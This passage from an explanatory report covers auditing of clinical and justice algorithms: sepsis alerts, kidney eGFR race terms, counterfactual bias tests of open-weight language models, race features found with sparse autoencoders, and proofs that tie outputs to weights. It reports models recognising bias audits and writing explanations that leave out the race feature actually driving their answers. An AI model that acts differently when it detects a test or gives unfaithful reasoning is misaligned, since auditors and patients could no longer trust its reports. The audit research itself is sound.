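A seller could honestly quote any of these figures. The way an auditor counts alerts makes an even larger difference. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system, which was running version 2 without local training. When they judged the model once per stay, its AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

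The count for each prediction is closer to what a doctor or nurse on the ward experiences. Hospitals often reduce the burden by muting alerts for some hours after each one. In the Tufts data, muting lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. Local training seems to help, but not enough to solve the problem. At the four systems Wong and colleagues studied, staff would still have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

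Hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that Epic responded to Patel and colleagues' review by saying it had mostly covered first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the current product, but it doesn't help hospitals that never upgraded.

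As with COMPAS, researchers could measure the model's performance from scores and outcomes, without seeing the formula. Singh nevertheless wanted more open-source models, which outsiders can test more easily and hospitals can switch off if the models prove useless.

### The race multiplier in the kidney equation

The equation that many US laboratories used to estimate kidney function was public from the start. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product from muscle, out of the blood, so a high level suggests poor kidney function. Laboratories convert the level into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that people in the United States with advanced kidney disease can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to about 20.

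A research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration published a widely used equation in 2009. For a man whose creatinine level, C, is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is

eGFR = 141 × (C/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

The group's 2021 equation has no race term, and the researchers fitted the other numbers again:

eGFR = 142 × (C/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

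Suppose that a 55-year-old man has a creatinine level of 3.6, which makes C/0.9 equal to 4.

| | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine term | 0.187 | 0.189 |
| Age term | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| eGFR if he is not Black | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| eGFR if he is Black | 20.8 | 19.1 |

Under the 2009 equation, a white man with these results could start building up waiting time, but a Black man with the same results could not. The multiplier would keep the Black man's eGFR above 20 until the figure without it fell to 17.3. If that figure fell by three points a year, he would start about 11 months later than the white man. The 2021 equation gives both men the same estimate, partly by raising the white man's, so he now reaches the threshold slightly later than before.

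### Why publication was not enough

Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital's data to find the problem with the cost target, and the sepsis researchers needed patient outcomes. Anyone who read the kidney equation could see the multiplier and work out its effect with a calculator, yet the equation stayed in general use for more than a decade.

The 2009 equation for estimating kidney function included a race multiplier because, in the data behind it, Black participants had higher measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level. An auditor who checked average accuracy would have found support for keeping the multiplier. The objection was that race is a crude stand-in for whatever causes the difference. It groups very different people together, and here it delayed care for patients who were already at a disadvantage.

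Simply deleting the multiplier would also have caused problems, because the 2009 equation would then have underestimated Black patients' kidney function on average, and doctors use the same figure to decide on drug doses. Critics therefore had to propose a replacement. The care-management algorithm, by contrast, never used race and needed a new target.

Even a convincing critic could not change the equation alone, because laboratories, kidney specialists and transplant centres all relied on it. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, which later recommended a race-neutral equation. In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for US transplant lists, required centres to use race-neutral calculations for new registrations. The obstacle had probably been a lack of agreement among bodies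 with the authority to act, rather than a lack of information.

### Giving back waiting time

The rule for new registrations did not help Black patients whose listing the old equation had already delayed. The network also required centres to adjust the waiting times of eligible Black candidates, using the race-neutral calculation to work out when they should have qualified.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of the 274 Black patients eligible for an adjustment at one centre had received one by April 2024. They gained 2.7 years on average, though half gained 1.7 years or less, and individual gains ranged from one month to 21 years. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list, and nine had died.

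The remaining 104 patients lacked the laboratory records required for the adjustment. A centre needs old creatinine results, possibly from a different hospital, to show when a patient should have qualified. Patients who received no extra time were more likely to have only recent blood tests from regular dialysis, which cannot show when their kidney function first fell to 20.

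## Testing open-weight language models on medical and legal decisions

The audits of the care-management and sepsis scores compared groups of real patients, who differed in many ways besides race. An auditor can test a language model more directly by describing one patient twice in ordinary text, with a single word changed, and seeing whether the advice changes. With an open-weight model, the auditor can repeat the test on their own computer as often as they like, then examine the activations that produced an answer.

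### Copies that hospitals run themselves

Privacy rules limit what hospitals can send to outside companies. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMedEval*, give this as a main reason to prefer open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own machines. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, write that hospitals increasingly run such models themselves. Their only example is a pilot in which 22 radiologists and trainees used an open-weight model on their institution's hardware, so routine use may still be modest. Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, compared models for extracting facts from clinical records. They judged commercial models better at complex reasoning and following a required format, and open models easier to audit and control.

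A local copy of a model helps an auditor in three ways. The downloaded file stays the same, whereas a company can change a hosted model without notice. The auditor also controls the settings, so another person can usually repeat the run and get the same answers. And an auditor working inside a hospital can test the model on real patient notes that could not lawfully leave the building.

Most published tests of these models are exams. Bi and colleagues gave 172 open models 326,100 medical questions, nearly all in Chinese, and one version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 81.8 per cent. They treat such scores as evidence of medical knowledge and warn that using the models on patients would require clinical trials and safety checks. An exam also can't show whether a model would give the same answer if the patient were of another race.

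### How a counterfactual audit works

A counterfactual audit tests for exactly that. The steps are roughly these:

1. Choose a case and a fixed question about it, such as how urgently the patient needs a doctor.
2. Record the model's answer to a reference version. This version either leaves out the patient's identity or describes one particular kind of patient, such as a white man.
3. Change one detail, such as race, name or insurance, and leave every other word alone.
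4. Ask again with the same settings, and count the changes in each direction.
5. Ask the reference question again without changing anything. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers will change anyway. The share that do is called the noise floor.
6. Repeat this for many cases, and correct for the number of comparisons. A study that makes a thousand comparisons can easily produce dozens of apparent differences by chance.

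Since the two versions of a case differ in only one detail, a consistent difference in the answers must come from that detail. The auditor doesn't have to adjust for other differences, whereas auditors of COMPAS had to adjust for age and criminal record and then argue about whether they had done it properly. However, the cases are often invented, and the answer may depend on how the auditor asks the question.

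### Ten models and 352 children

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on cases of children arriving at an emergency department. The models had to assign each case a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (probably needs no tests or procedures). The cases were 352 real visits with fairly complete notes, plus 245 written in the style of the index's training handbook.

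The researchers first gave each model the case without information about race, language or family circumstances. They then added one of 39 short lines, such as "Requires interpreter at triage", and asked again. The prompt included an instruction to ignore such details unless they changed how urgent the case was.

Before looking for bias, the researchers ran all ten models five times on the same 352 cases. Seven gave identical answers each time, and two nearly did. The researchers dropped the tenth, a small medical model called MedGemma-4B-PT, because it gave the same answer in all five runs in under 4 per cent of cases. The table shows the results for six of the remaining nine when the added line gave the child's race or language.

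| Model | Unchanged, real visits | Moved by more than one level, real visits | Unchanged, handbook cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, further trained for triage | 95% | 0% | 96% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 89% | 2% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 2% | 84% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 60% | 30% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 20% | 74% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 28% | 55% | 25% |

Neither size nor medical training protected a model. GPT-OSS-120B has 120 billion parameters and changed its answer more often than not, while the smallest models in the table were the steadiest. (The figures for MedGemma-27B-Text-IT need some caution, because the paper's overall rate of change for that model is lower than they would allow.)

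The researchers trained the steadiest model themselves, on about 117,000 computer-written cases labelled with urgency levels that nurses had assigned. A model could pass this audit by ignoring every added line, so they sensibly also added lines that ought to matter. When the line said the child was having a seizure, their model raised the urgency in every case, while the original Qwen2.5-7B did so in 86 per cent. The handbook result is less convincing, because the training material also included 245 handbook-style cases, which may be the same ones used in the test.

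These figures are easy to misread as rates of discrimination. The reference version had no added line at all, so they count any reaction to any extra line. The paper breaks the results down further for the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. For the original version, its percentages correspond to these numbers of children out of 352:

| Line added | Became less urgent | Became more urgent | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
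| White | 31 | 25 | 6 less urgent |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 37 | 30 | 7 less urgent |
| English-speaking | 50 | 17 | 33 less urgent |
| Needs an interpreter | 31 | 60 | 29 more urgent |
| Stable housing | 64 | 2 | 62 less urgent |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 9 | 55 | 46 more urgent |

The net difference by race was one child. The model was inconsistent, but it did not clearly favour white or Black children. Language and housing had real effects, as children who needed an interpreter or had no stable home moved up the queue. This may be harmless caution, but an emergency department has one queue, so some other child would wait longer.

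### Pain ratings for eight versions of each patient

Young and Matthews asked whether language models repeat a well-documented failing of doctors in the United States, who treat pain less fully in Black and Hispanic patients than in white ones. No laboratory test can determine how much pain someone is in. A model trained on medical writing might have learned the same pattern of undertreatment.

Their first study ran four open-weight models on six invented cases of acute pain, including a broken thigh bone and a migraine. Each case was repeated with the patient as a man and as a woman of each of four races. One version of the text stated the patient's race and sex, while another gave only a name, with two names for each group. The second study covered 17 models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in 24 configurations, and added 50 cases that a clinician had written for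 an older dataset called Q-Pain. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment, giving 58,080 answers in the second study.

Of its 1,386 comparisons with a white man, 25 were statistically significant before correction, but none were after correction for the whole set. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in average pain rating was 0.17 points. A less strict correction, applied within each model, left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients. For instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning mode on offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men with the same symptoms.

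The evidence is strong on pain ratings but weaker on opioids. Tests on the six invented opioid cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Tests on the 50 Q-Pain cases lowered that limit to about 16 points at worst, and to under 10 for most comparisons.

The study also shows how to avoid two auditing mistakes. An early version of the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. An audit built on those cases would have found perfect equality without testing anything. The second mistake is to ignore the noise floor, which is how often a model's answers differ between identical prompts. Ministral 3's answer on strong opioids changed in 19 per cent of pairs when the patient's identity changed, but it also changed in 17 per cent of pairs when the text stayed the same.

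One name accounted for nearly all of the difference when Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. Of the two white male names tested, Greg Baker averaged 7.67, while Todd Walsh averaged 7.77, much like everyone else. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a small bias against white men.

Differences between the models were far larger than any between patients. On the Q-Pain cases, one model recommended the high opioid dose for the white man in 6 per cent of answers and another did in 93 per cent. The 6 per cent came from a copy of Gemma 3 compressed to 4 bits per weight and run on a local workstation. A 16-bit copy of the same model, reached through a commercial service, recommended the high dose in 31 per cent of answers. The software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause. Whatever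 the cause, a hospital can't assume that an audit of one copy holds for another.

### When the test itself moves the answer

Another way to look for bias is to send identical applications under different names, as economists have long done with employers. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sending 40,726 requests to five models, two of them open-weight. They took 12 profiles each of job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients, and attached names chosen to suggest Black, white, Hispanic or Asian men and women. The models rated one profile at a time, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four profiles together.

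Vohra and Ravikiran used the three formats to test a claim from an earlier study of charitable aid, which had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them singly but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If this pattern were general, the form of the question could explain why many audits contradict each other. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the pattern. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction, and switching between rating and ranking did not detectably change the gaps between groups. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56 per cent of applicants overall, and the rates for Black and white applicants were within half a percentage point of each other.

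To learn how small a bias they could detect, the researchers added artificial biases to the triage rankings. They measured an added gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The result is most reliable for hiring, where they collected extra rankings. For loans and emergency patients, they could have missed a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study.

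The profile listed first gained about 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to the largest one for race. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports a more extreme effect in models that choose from fixed options, where swapping two options changed between 0 and 73 per cent of choices. An auditor who always lists the white applicant first could easily mistake the effect of position for racial bias.

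Models can also detect an audit. All five models declared a tie every time the four profiles were identical apart from the names, and every time they differed only in a hobby. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models called it a fairness or bias test about 89 per cent of the time. These ties do not show how a model would rank real applicants, who are never identical. The researchers therefore relied on lists of profiles that varied in quality, where the models mentioned being tested without being asked only 2 per cent of the time.

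Vohra and Ravikiran nearly misread one of their side experiments, in which rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. The Black and white names in that batch had been attached to different applications. On the applications that appeared with both Black and white names, the effect was 0.01 points.

### Doubtful diagnoses and loaded words

The results so far suggest that race by itself has little effect. Two other 2026 studies found large effects, but their results depend on where they measured them.

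*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on 1,152 short case descriptions written for the study. Half described textbook anorexia, and the rest described similar patients in vaguer terms, with hints of depression. Every description opened with the patient's race, gender, age, income, level of English and neighbourhood.

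In the textbook cases, the models diagnosed anorexia essentially every time, regardless of the patient's demographics. In the vague cases, they diagnosed it only 24 per cent of the time on average, and demographics strongly influenced the diagnosis. Black patients had six times white patients' odds of a depression diagnosis, and Latino patients had more than nine times. (If a white patient had a 10 per cent chance of the diagnosis, six times the odds would give a Black patient about a 40 per cent chance, not 60.) Asian patients had nearly three times the odds of an anorexia diagnosis, and women had less than half the odds that men had.

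Models may fall back on group stereotypes when the symptoms do not settle the matter, but this can explain only part of the results. It fits the pain audit to some extent, because nine of the 17 configurations tested on the Q-Pain cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95 per cent of the time, which left little room for any other patient to be offered one more often. It does not explain why Vohra and Ravikiran found no gap in shortlisting, since a rate of 56 per cent left plenty of room for one.

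The kind of question may matter as well. Medical writing often describes which groups tend to get which illnesses, so race may affect a model's diagnosis more than its estimate of how much a broken leg hurts. Nobody has yet tested this directly by asking the same models both kinds of question with the same identities.

In the second study, *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the tone of the notes rather than the patient's identity. They wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 phrases with disparaging ones that real clinicians use. For example, where a neutral note might say that a patient "still has 10/10 pain", the disparaging version said he was "insisting" on it. Vital signs and test results stayed the same.

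All nine models recommended less treatment after reading the disparaging notes, and a single disparaging sentence was enough to shift their decisions. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient's account had the largest effect. The disparaging language influenced decisions much more than the patient's name, age, sex or race did. Giving the models more time to reason reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, and asking a model to rewrite the note neutrally first reduced it less.

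Some of the paired phrases differ in medical meaning as well as tone. "Narcotic dependent" implies a diagnosis that "typically requires opioid pain medication" does not, so part of the shift could be a fair response to different information. The scoring also treated more treatment as better, which isn't always true of opioids. Still, the finding is a serious problem for the usual kind of audit, which swaps "Black" for "white" in the note. If clinicians write this way more often about Black patients, a model that ignored race completely would still give those patients less care, and the swap would not reveal it.

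Dialect can also signal race. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models statements in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the speakers. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death, although the prompts did not mention race. This is still the best-known test of language models on criminal verdicts, but its models are now several generations old. None of the 2026 audits described here used dialect or asked for a verdict, a sentence or a bail decision, and Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results may not apply to dialect. The evidence that newer models treat a named patient fairly is therefore only weak evidence of how they would judge a defendant from a transcript of the defendant's own words.

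The audits' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Compared on equal terms, the original Qwen2.5-7B in the triage study treated Black and white children about the same, and the pain and hiring studies found similarly even treatment by race in other models. Disparities appear in ambiguous cases and when someone's choice of words conveys race. A hospital auditing its own model would probably learn most from its most ambiguous notes, in the staff's original wording.

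### Finding race inside a model

All of these tests need only black-box access, and they show whether an answer changed but not why. An auditor who has the weights can also look for where the model represents race.

This is difficult because a language model does not keep race in one spot. At each word it computes a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, and each number plays a part in representing many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list in a more readable form. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a standard version. The autoencoder turns the activations x into a longer list z, called features, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

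‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the features)

The first part penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the strength of that second penalty. As a result, nearly all the features are zero for any given word, and the others often each correspond to one recognisable idea. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common.

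*Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) examines two small versions of Google's Gemma 2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using ready-made autoencoders with about 16,000 features. The published labels for these features came from general text and were sometimes badly wrong for medicine. For example, a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to mentions of heart-valve replacements.

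They ran hospital discharge notes for Black and white patients through both models and trained a simple classifier to predict each patient's race from the features. Only 4.3 per cent of the notes mentioned race. In each model, the feature that most strongly predicted that a patient was Black responded to phrases such as "African American", to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

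Ahsan and Wallace tested whether a feature that activates on both "African American" and "cocaine" affected models' decisions, since it might be a harmless by-product of which words appear together. They gave two models 500 summaries of hospital stays, asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and increased the feature while the models worked. The share of patients flagged as a risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing the matching feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively.

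These figures show that the association exists and can change the model's answer, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so with real patients. The researchers chose how much to amplify the feature partly by looking for a high rate of "yes" answers, and they tried settings up to five times the strongest activation in the text, a level no ordinary note would produce.

### Reasons that leave out the reason

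Ahsan and Wallace also told the models to state the patient's race on the first line and then explain their answer. With the feature turned up, the smaller model always wrote that the patient was Black, and the larger one did so in 78 per cent of cases. They searched the explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In one example, turning up the feature changed the model's answer from "no" to "yes", and the model gave the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as its reasons.

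The explanation sounds like something a careful doctor might write, and a doctor who relied on it to check for bias would have found none. But a model generates its reasoning one word after another, like the rest of its text, and that reasoning doesn't have to match the calculation that determined the answer. Researchers call reasoning that doesn't match unfaithful. Rudin's objection to adding simple explanations to complicated models is similar, but here the model that gave the answer also wrote the false explanation, in fluent prose.

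This situation was artificial because the researchers had changed the model's activations, and perhaps no model could be expected to report that. Even so, the result shows that a model's written reasoning can't prove that race played no part in its decision.

### Removing the feature

If turning a feature up causes bias, turning it off might remove the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tested this on an easy task, in which the models invented a patient with a given condition. They compared turning the feature off with a plain instruction to avoid stereotypes. The table gives the share of invented patients who were Black.

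| Condition (model) | Before | With the instruction | With the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2 billion parameters) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2 billion) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9 billion) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

They then moved to tasks closer to hospital work, such as judging from a patient's notes whether he was at risk of cocaine abuse. To catch small effects, they measured how much more likely the model was to answer "yes" than "no". An auditor usually can't see this from the answer alone. In every task, the measurement differed between Black and white versions of the same patient. On the Q-Pain cases, the smaller model leaned towards giving Black patients pain relief, while the larger one leaned the other way.

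Switching off the race features hardly helped. Even switching off seven or nine at once moved the lean towards "yes" or "no" by less than 3 per cent. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of the five tests, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race becomes mixed up with medical concepts in a long clinical note, so no small set of features contains it. If so, removing more features could also remove medical information.

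Peng and colleagues find the same pattern across the wider research. Sparse autoencoders tend to perform worse than simpler methods when someone already knows which concept to detect or change, partly because the activations they reconstruct always contain a little less information than the originals. They do better at finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

An auditor who tests for bias by swapping words has to decide in advance which words to swap. The race feature in Gemma can help them find candidates they might not have considered, such as a note about time in prison, and an ordinary counterfactual audit can then measure how much these matter. Other methods may be better for correcting the bias. Ahsan and Wallace mention one by Karvonen and Marks (2025), who worked on hiring. It finds the overall direction in a model's activations that separates one group from another and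 cancels it while the model runs, without an autoencoder.

It is unclear how far the feature findings extend to current models. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and both versions are small. Ahsan and Wallace saw similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, a newer open-weight model from OpenAI, but did not repeat all of their experiments on it.

### What the training data would add

An auditor can use a model's weights to show that it links Black patients with cocaine, but not to find where it learned the link. With the training data, an auditor could count how often the two appear together, and could retrain the model without those passages to see whether the link weakens. The data would also show whether a model had been trained on the published cases used to test it. Q-Pain has been public since 2021, so some of the models that Young and Matthews tested may have been trained on it. Every version of a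 patient would benefit equally, so the comparison between versions would still be fair, but a model might behave better on familiar cases than on new ones.

Few medical models are released with their weights, code and training datasets. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2026) describes four that are. The datasets include 1.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of medical material and 276,000 examples for training the models to prefer safer answers. Someone who suspected that the Aloe models were biased could search all of this data.

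But two Aloe models build on Meta's Llama 3.1 and two on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the released data covers only the medical training that came afterwards. An auditor could compare an Aloe model with its base model to tell whether the medical training had strengthened a link between race and cocaine. If the base model already had the link, the auditor could not trace it further without Meta's or Alibaba's training data. That kind of tracing requires a model like OLMo, whose developers published its data from the start of training.

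## Whether the audited model is the one that decides

A hospital can download a model that auditors have passed and still make its decisions with something quite different. Seven things stand between a published model and a decision about a person:

- Fine-tuning, or further training on the operator's own cases, changes the weights themselves. In the triage audit, it made one model's answers steadier.
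- Instructions go in front of every case. A hospital that left out the triage audit's instruction about social details would have an untested set-up.
- Retrieved documents are texts that the system looks up and adds to the case. Sugihara and colleagues warn that an outdated or inaccurate database can lead a model to assign the wrong diagnosis codes.
- Data preparation turns records into the model's input. Sugihara and colleagues also note that models can do worse when some notes have "heart attack" and others "myocardial infarction", so two hospitals that handle such terms differently may get different answers.
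- The cut-off determines which scores lead to action. Hospitals using the second Epic Sepsis Model needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases.
- Updates can change any of these. New York's DNA laboratory altered its program without telling the commission that had approved it.
- A person reads the output, and may misread it, ignore it or overrule it.

How a hospital runs the model file can also affect the advice it gets. In the pain audit, two copies of Gemma 3 gave quite different advice on opioids.

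An audit of published weights is therefore evidence about only one part of a system. Casper and colleagues say that auditors who don't know how a system is deployed cannot practically assess its effects on society. The audit is still useful, especially if it finds something wrong. A link between Black patients and cocaine in a model's weights will probably survive in a system built on that model unless somebody removes it. A clean result is less reliable, because any of the hospital's additions could introduce a bias that the auditor couldn't see. An operator can also make a system look fair during an inspection.

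### One model, two cut-offs

The cut-off is easy to overlook because an operator can change it without changing the model. In this invented example, a county uses a risk model to decide whom to hold before trial, and the model is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people.

| Score | Share who reoffend | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 30% | 400 | 100 |
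| Low | 10% | 500 | 800 |

In group A, 230 people reoffend and 770 do not, while in group B, 170 reoffend and 830 do not. The error rates depend on which scores the county flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only high scores flagged: false positive rate | 5% (40 of 770) | 5% (40 of 830) |
| Only high scores flagged: false negative rate | 74% (170 of 230) | 65% (110 of 170) |
| High and medium scores flagged: false positive rate | 42% (320 of 770) | 13% (110 of 830) |
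| High and medium scores flagged: false negative rate | 22% (50 of 230) | 47% (80 of 170) |

An auditor who tested the model with only high scores flagged would find almost no difference in false positives between groups A and B. Suppose that someone then commits a serious crime after release, and the county responds by flagging medium scores too. People in group A who would not have reoffended become three times as likely to be held as their counterparts in group B, and the gap in false negatives reverses. This happens without any change to the model, because group A has four times as many people with medium scores.

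COMPAS had a milder version of this problem. The gap ProPublica found in false positive rates was nearly twice as large when it counted both medium and high scores as flags as when it counted only high scores. An operator who changes the cut-off needs a new error table, even if the earlier audit was excellent.

### Recording the version and rerunning the case

The weakest remedy is a record of exactly which system was running. An operator can identify the model file by its hash, a short string calculated from the file's whole contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so anyone with the published model can check whether its hash matches the recorded one. The record also has to cover the instructions, the preparation code, the collection of documents and the cut-off.

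In the Caneiro murder case, Nathan Adams could not confirm that the STRmix source code he read belonged to the version the laboratory had run. A hash of the laboratory's finished program would have helped, but Adams would also have had to build the program from the source code and check that its hash matched. This check works only if building the same code twice produces identical files.

A version record is also only the operator's claim about what was generally running. A log of each decision is stronger evidence if it holds enough to rerun a past case. The completed form is enough for a points table, but a language model's log needs the prepared text, any retrieved passages, the instructions, the settings (including the seed, the starting number for random choices), the full output and what staff did next. Glenn Rodríguez needed this kind of rerun, with the wrong answer on his COMPAS form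 corrected.

Even with a complete log, an auditor may not be able to reproduce a language model's answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that ordinary model arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on the software, the number of cases processed together and the order of additions. The order matters because computers round after each addition. With three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Such a difference changes the model's next word only when two candidates are nearly tied, but one changed word can change everything after it. Reruns on an unchanged set-up often reproduce the original answer, as they did for most models in the triage audit.

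A checker can allow for the rounding by comparing the model's internal values instead of its words. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, stores a 258-byte summary of these values for every 32 tokens of output. Someone with the same weights then repeats the calculation and checks whether the values are close enough. In its tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. A similar method, DiFR, listed by the research programme MATS, can detect almost perfectly from two tokens whether an operator has compressed a model to 4 bits per weight.

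Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that these checks have a practical limit, because the checker must have the weights, the full text of the case and the seed. A defence expert could have all three if the court used an open-weight model and kept a good log. With a closed model, only an auditor with special access could do the check.

### Testing the system where it is used

A log records what a system did, but checking whether it was right requires local validation, which means running the whole system, with its local settings, on local cases and comparing its output with what happened. A hospital can do this before launch by running the system without showing staff the scores. It then waits for the outcomes and draws up an error table for each group at the cut-off it intends to use. Local validation matters because a score can fail in a particular place, as one of the Public Safety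 Assessment's scores did in the Pennington County study.

After an update, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same cases, so that any difference in their outputs must come from the update. Patient and defendant outcomes are harder to interpret once a system is in use, because its decisions affect them. For example, a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, and a patient who gets antibiotics early may never meet the definition of sepsis.

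Small samples are probably the bigger obstacle. If a hospital has had 40 sepsis cases among its Black patients and the model missed 30 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The hospital would need about 400 cases to bring that below five points, and the seller may well release another update first. Small hospitals would have to pool their results, which helps only if their settings are similar.

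Some laws require a new assessment when a system changes. Cen and Alur list several, including a Canadian directive on automated decisions by federal institutions. These rules do little if operators don't count a new cut-off or a reworded instruction as a change.

### Proving which weights produced an output

Local validation is evidence about the tested system, and the operator could be using a different one by the time a particular patient arrives. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the same problem for anyone who uses a model over the internet. A routing service might substitute another model to save money, or an attacker might tamper with the text. Song also lists compressed weights, shortened context and altered hidden instructions, and says that users cannot detect occasional substitutions from the text alone.

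A cryptographic proof can tie one output to one set of weights. It works roughly like this:

1. The operator calculates a commitment from the weights and publishes it. Like a hash, this is a short string, and the operator cannot feasibly find different weights that match it.
2. An auditor tests the model behind the commitment. If the weights are public, anyone can recalculate the commitment to make sure it belongs to them. If they are secret, the auditor needs private access or a proof with every test answer.
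3. When the operator uses the model on a real case, it produces a proof along with the output.
4. A checker, such as a defendant's expert, runs a public program on the commitment, the case, the output and the proof. The program accepts or rejects the proof without needing the weights.

The statement the operator proves is

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the output, W the weights behind the commitment, x the full input and r the seed. F is the model's calculation, with every rounding step fixed in advance.

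The checker can verify this calculation without repeating it. The operator's software turns the claim that every step is correct into claims about polynomials, and the checker tests these at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If the checker picks from vastly more than d points, a false claim will almost certainly fail the test.

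A zero-knowledge proof also mixes in random numbers, so the checker learns nothing about W except that the statement is true. The usual reason for wanting this, given by Wang (2025) in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, is that weights are expensive to produce and their owners may refuse to reveal them.

### Cost and scale

*zkGPT* (2025), by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a system for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The system took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. By November 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve could handle Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg's Sable handles models of about 32 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. FlashProve's times in the table come from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method.

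| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| What the proof covers | A text of 4,096 tokens | The next token after a prompt of 1,024 |
| Time to prove | 92.5 seconds | 58.8 seconds |
| Time to check | 19 seconds | About 21 seconds |
| Size of the proof | About 141 MB | About 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Solberg found that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it covers. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. The ratios have different baselines, so they are a poor guide to which system is faster.

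The cost of a proof is often bearable for these decisions. Solberg prices a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, far less than a bail hearing costs. A hospital that rescored every patient every few minutes would find proofs harder to afford. A court without a graphics processor would also struggle, since *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports only 57 tokens a minute on an ordinary processor for a model with 0.27 billion parameters.

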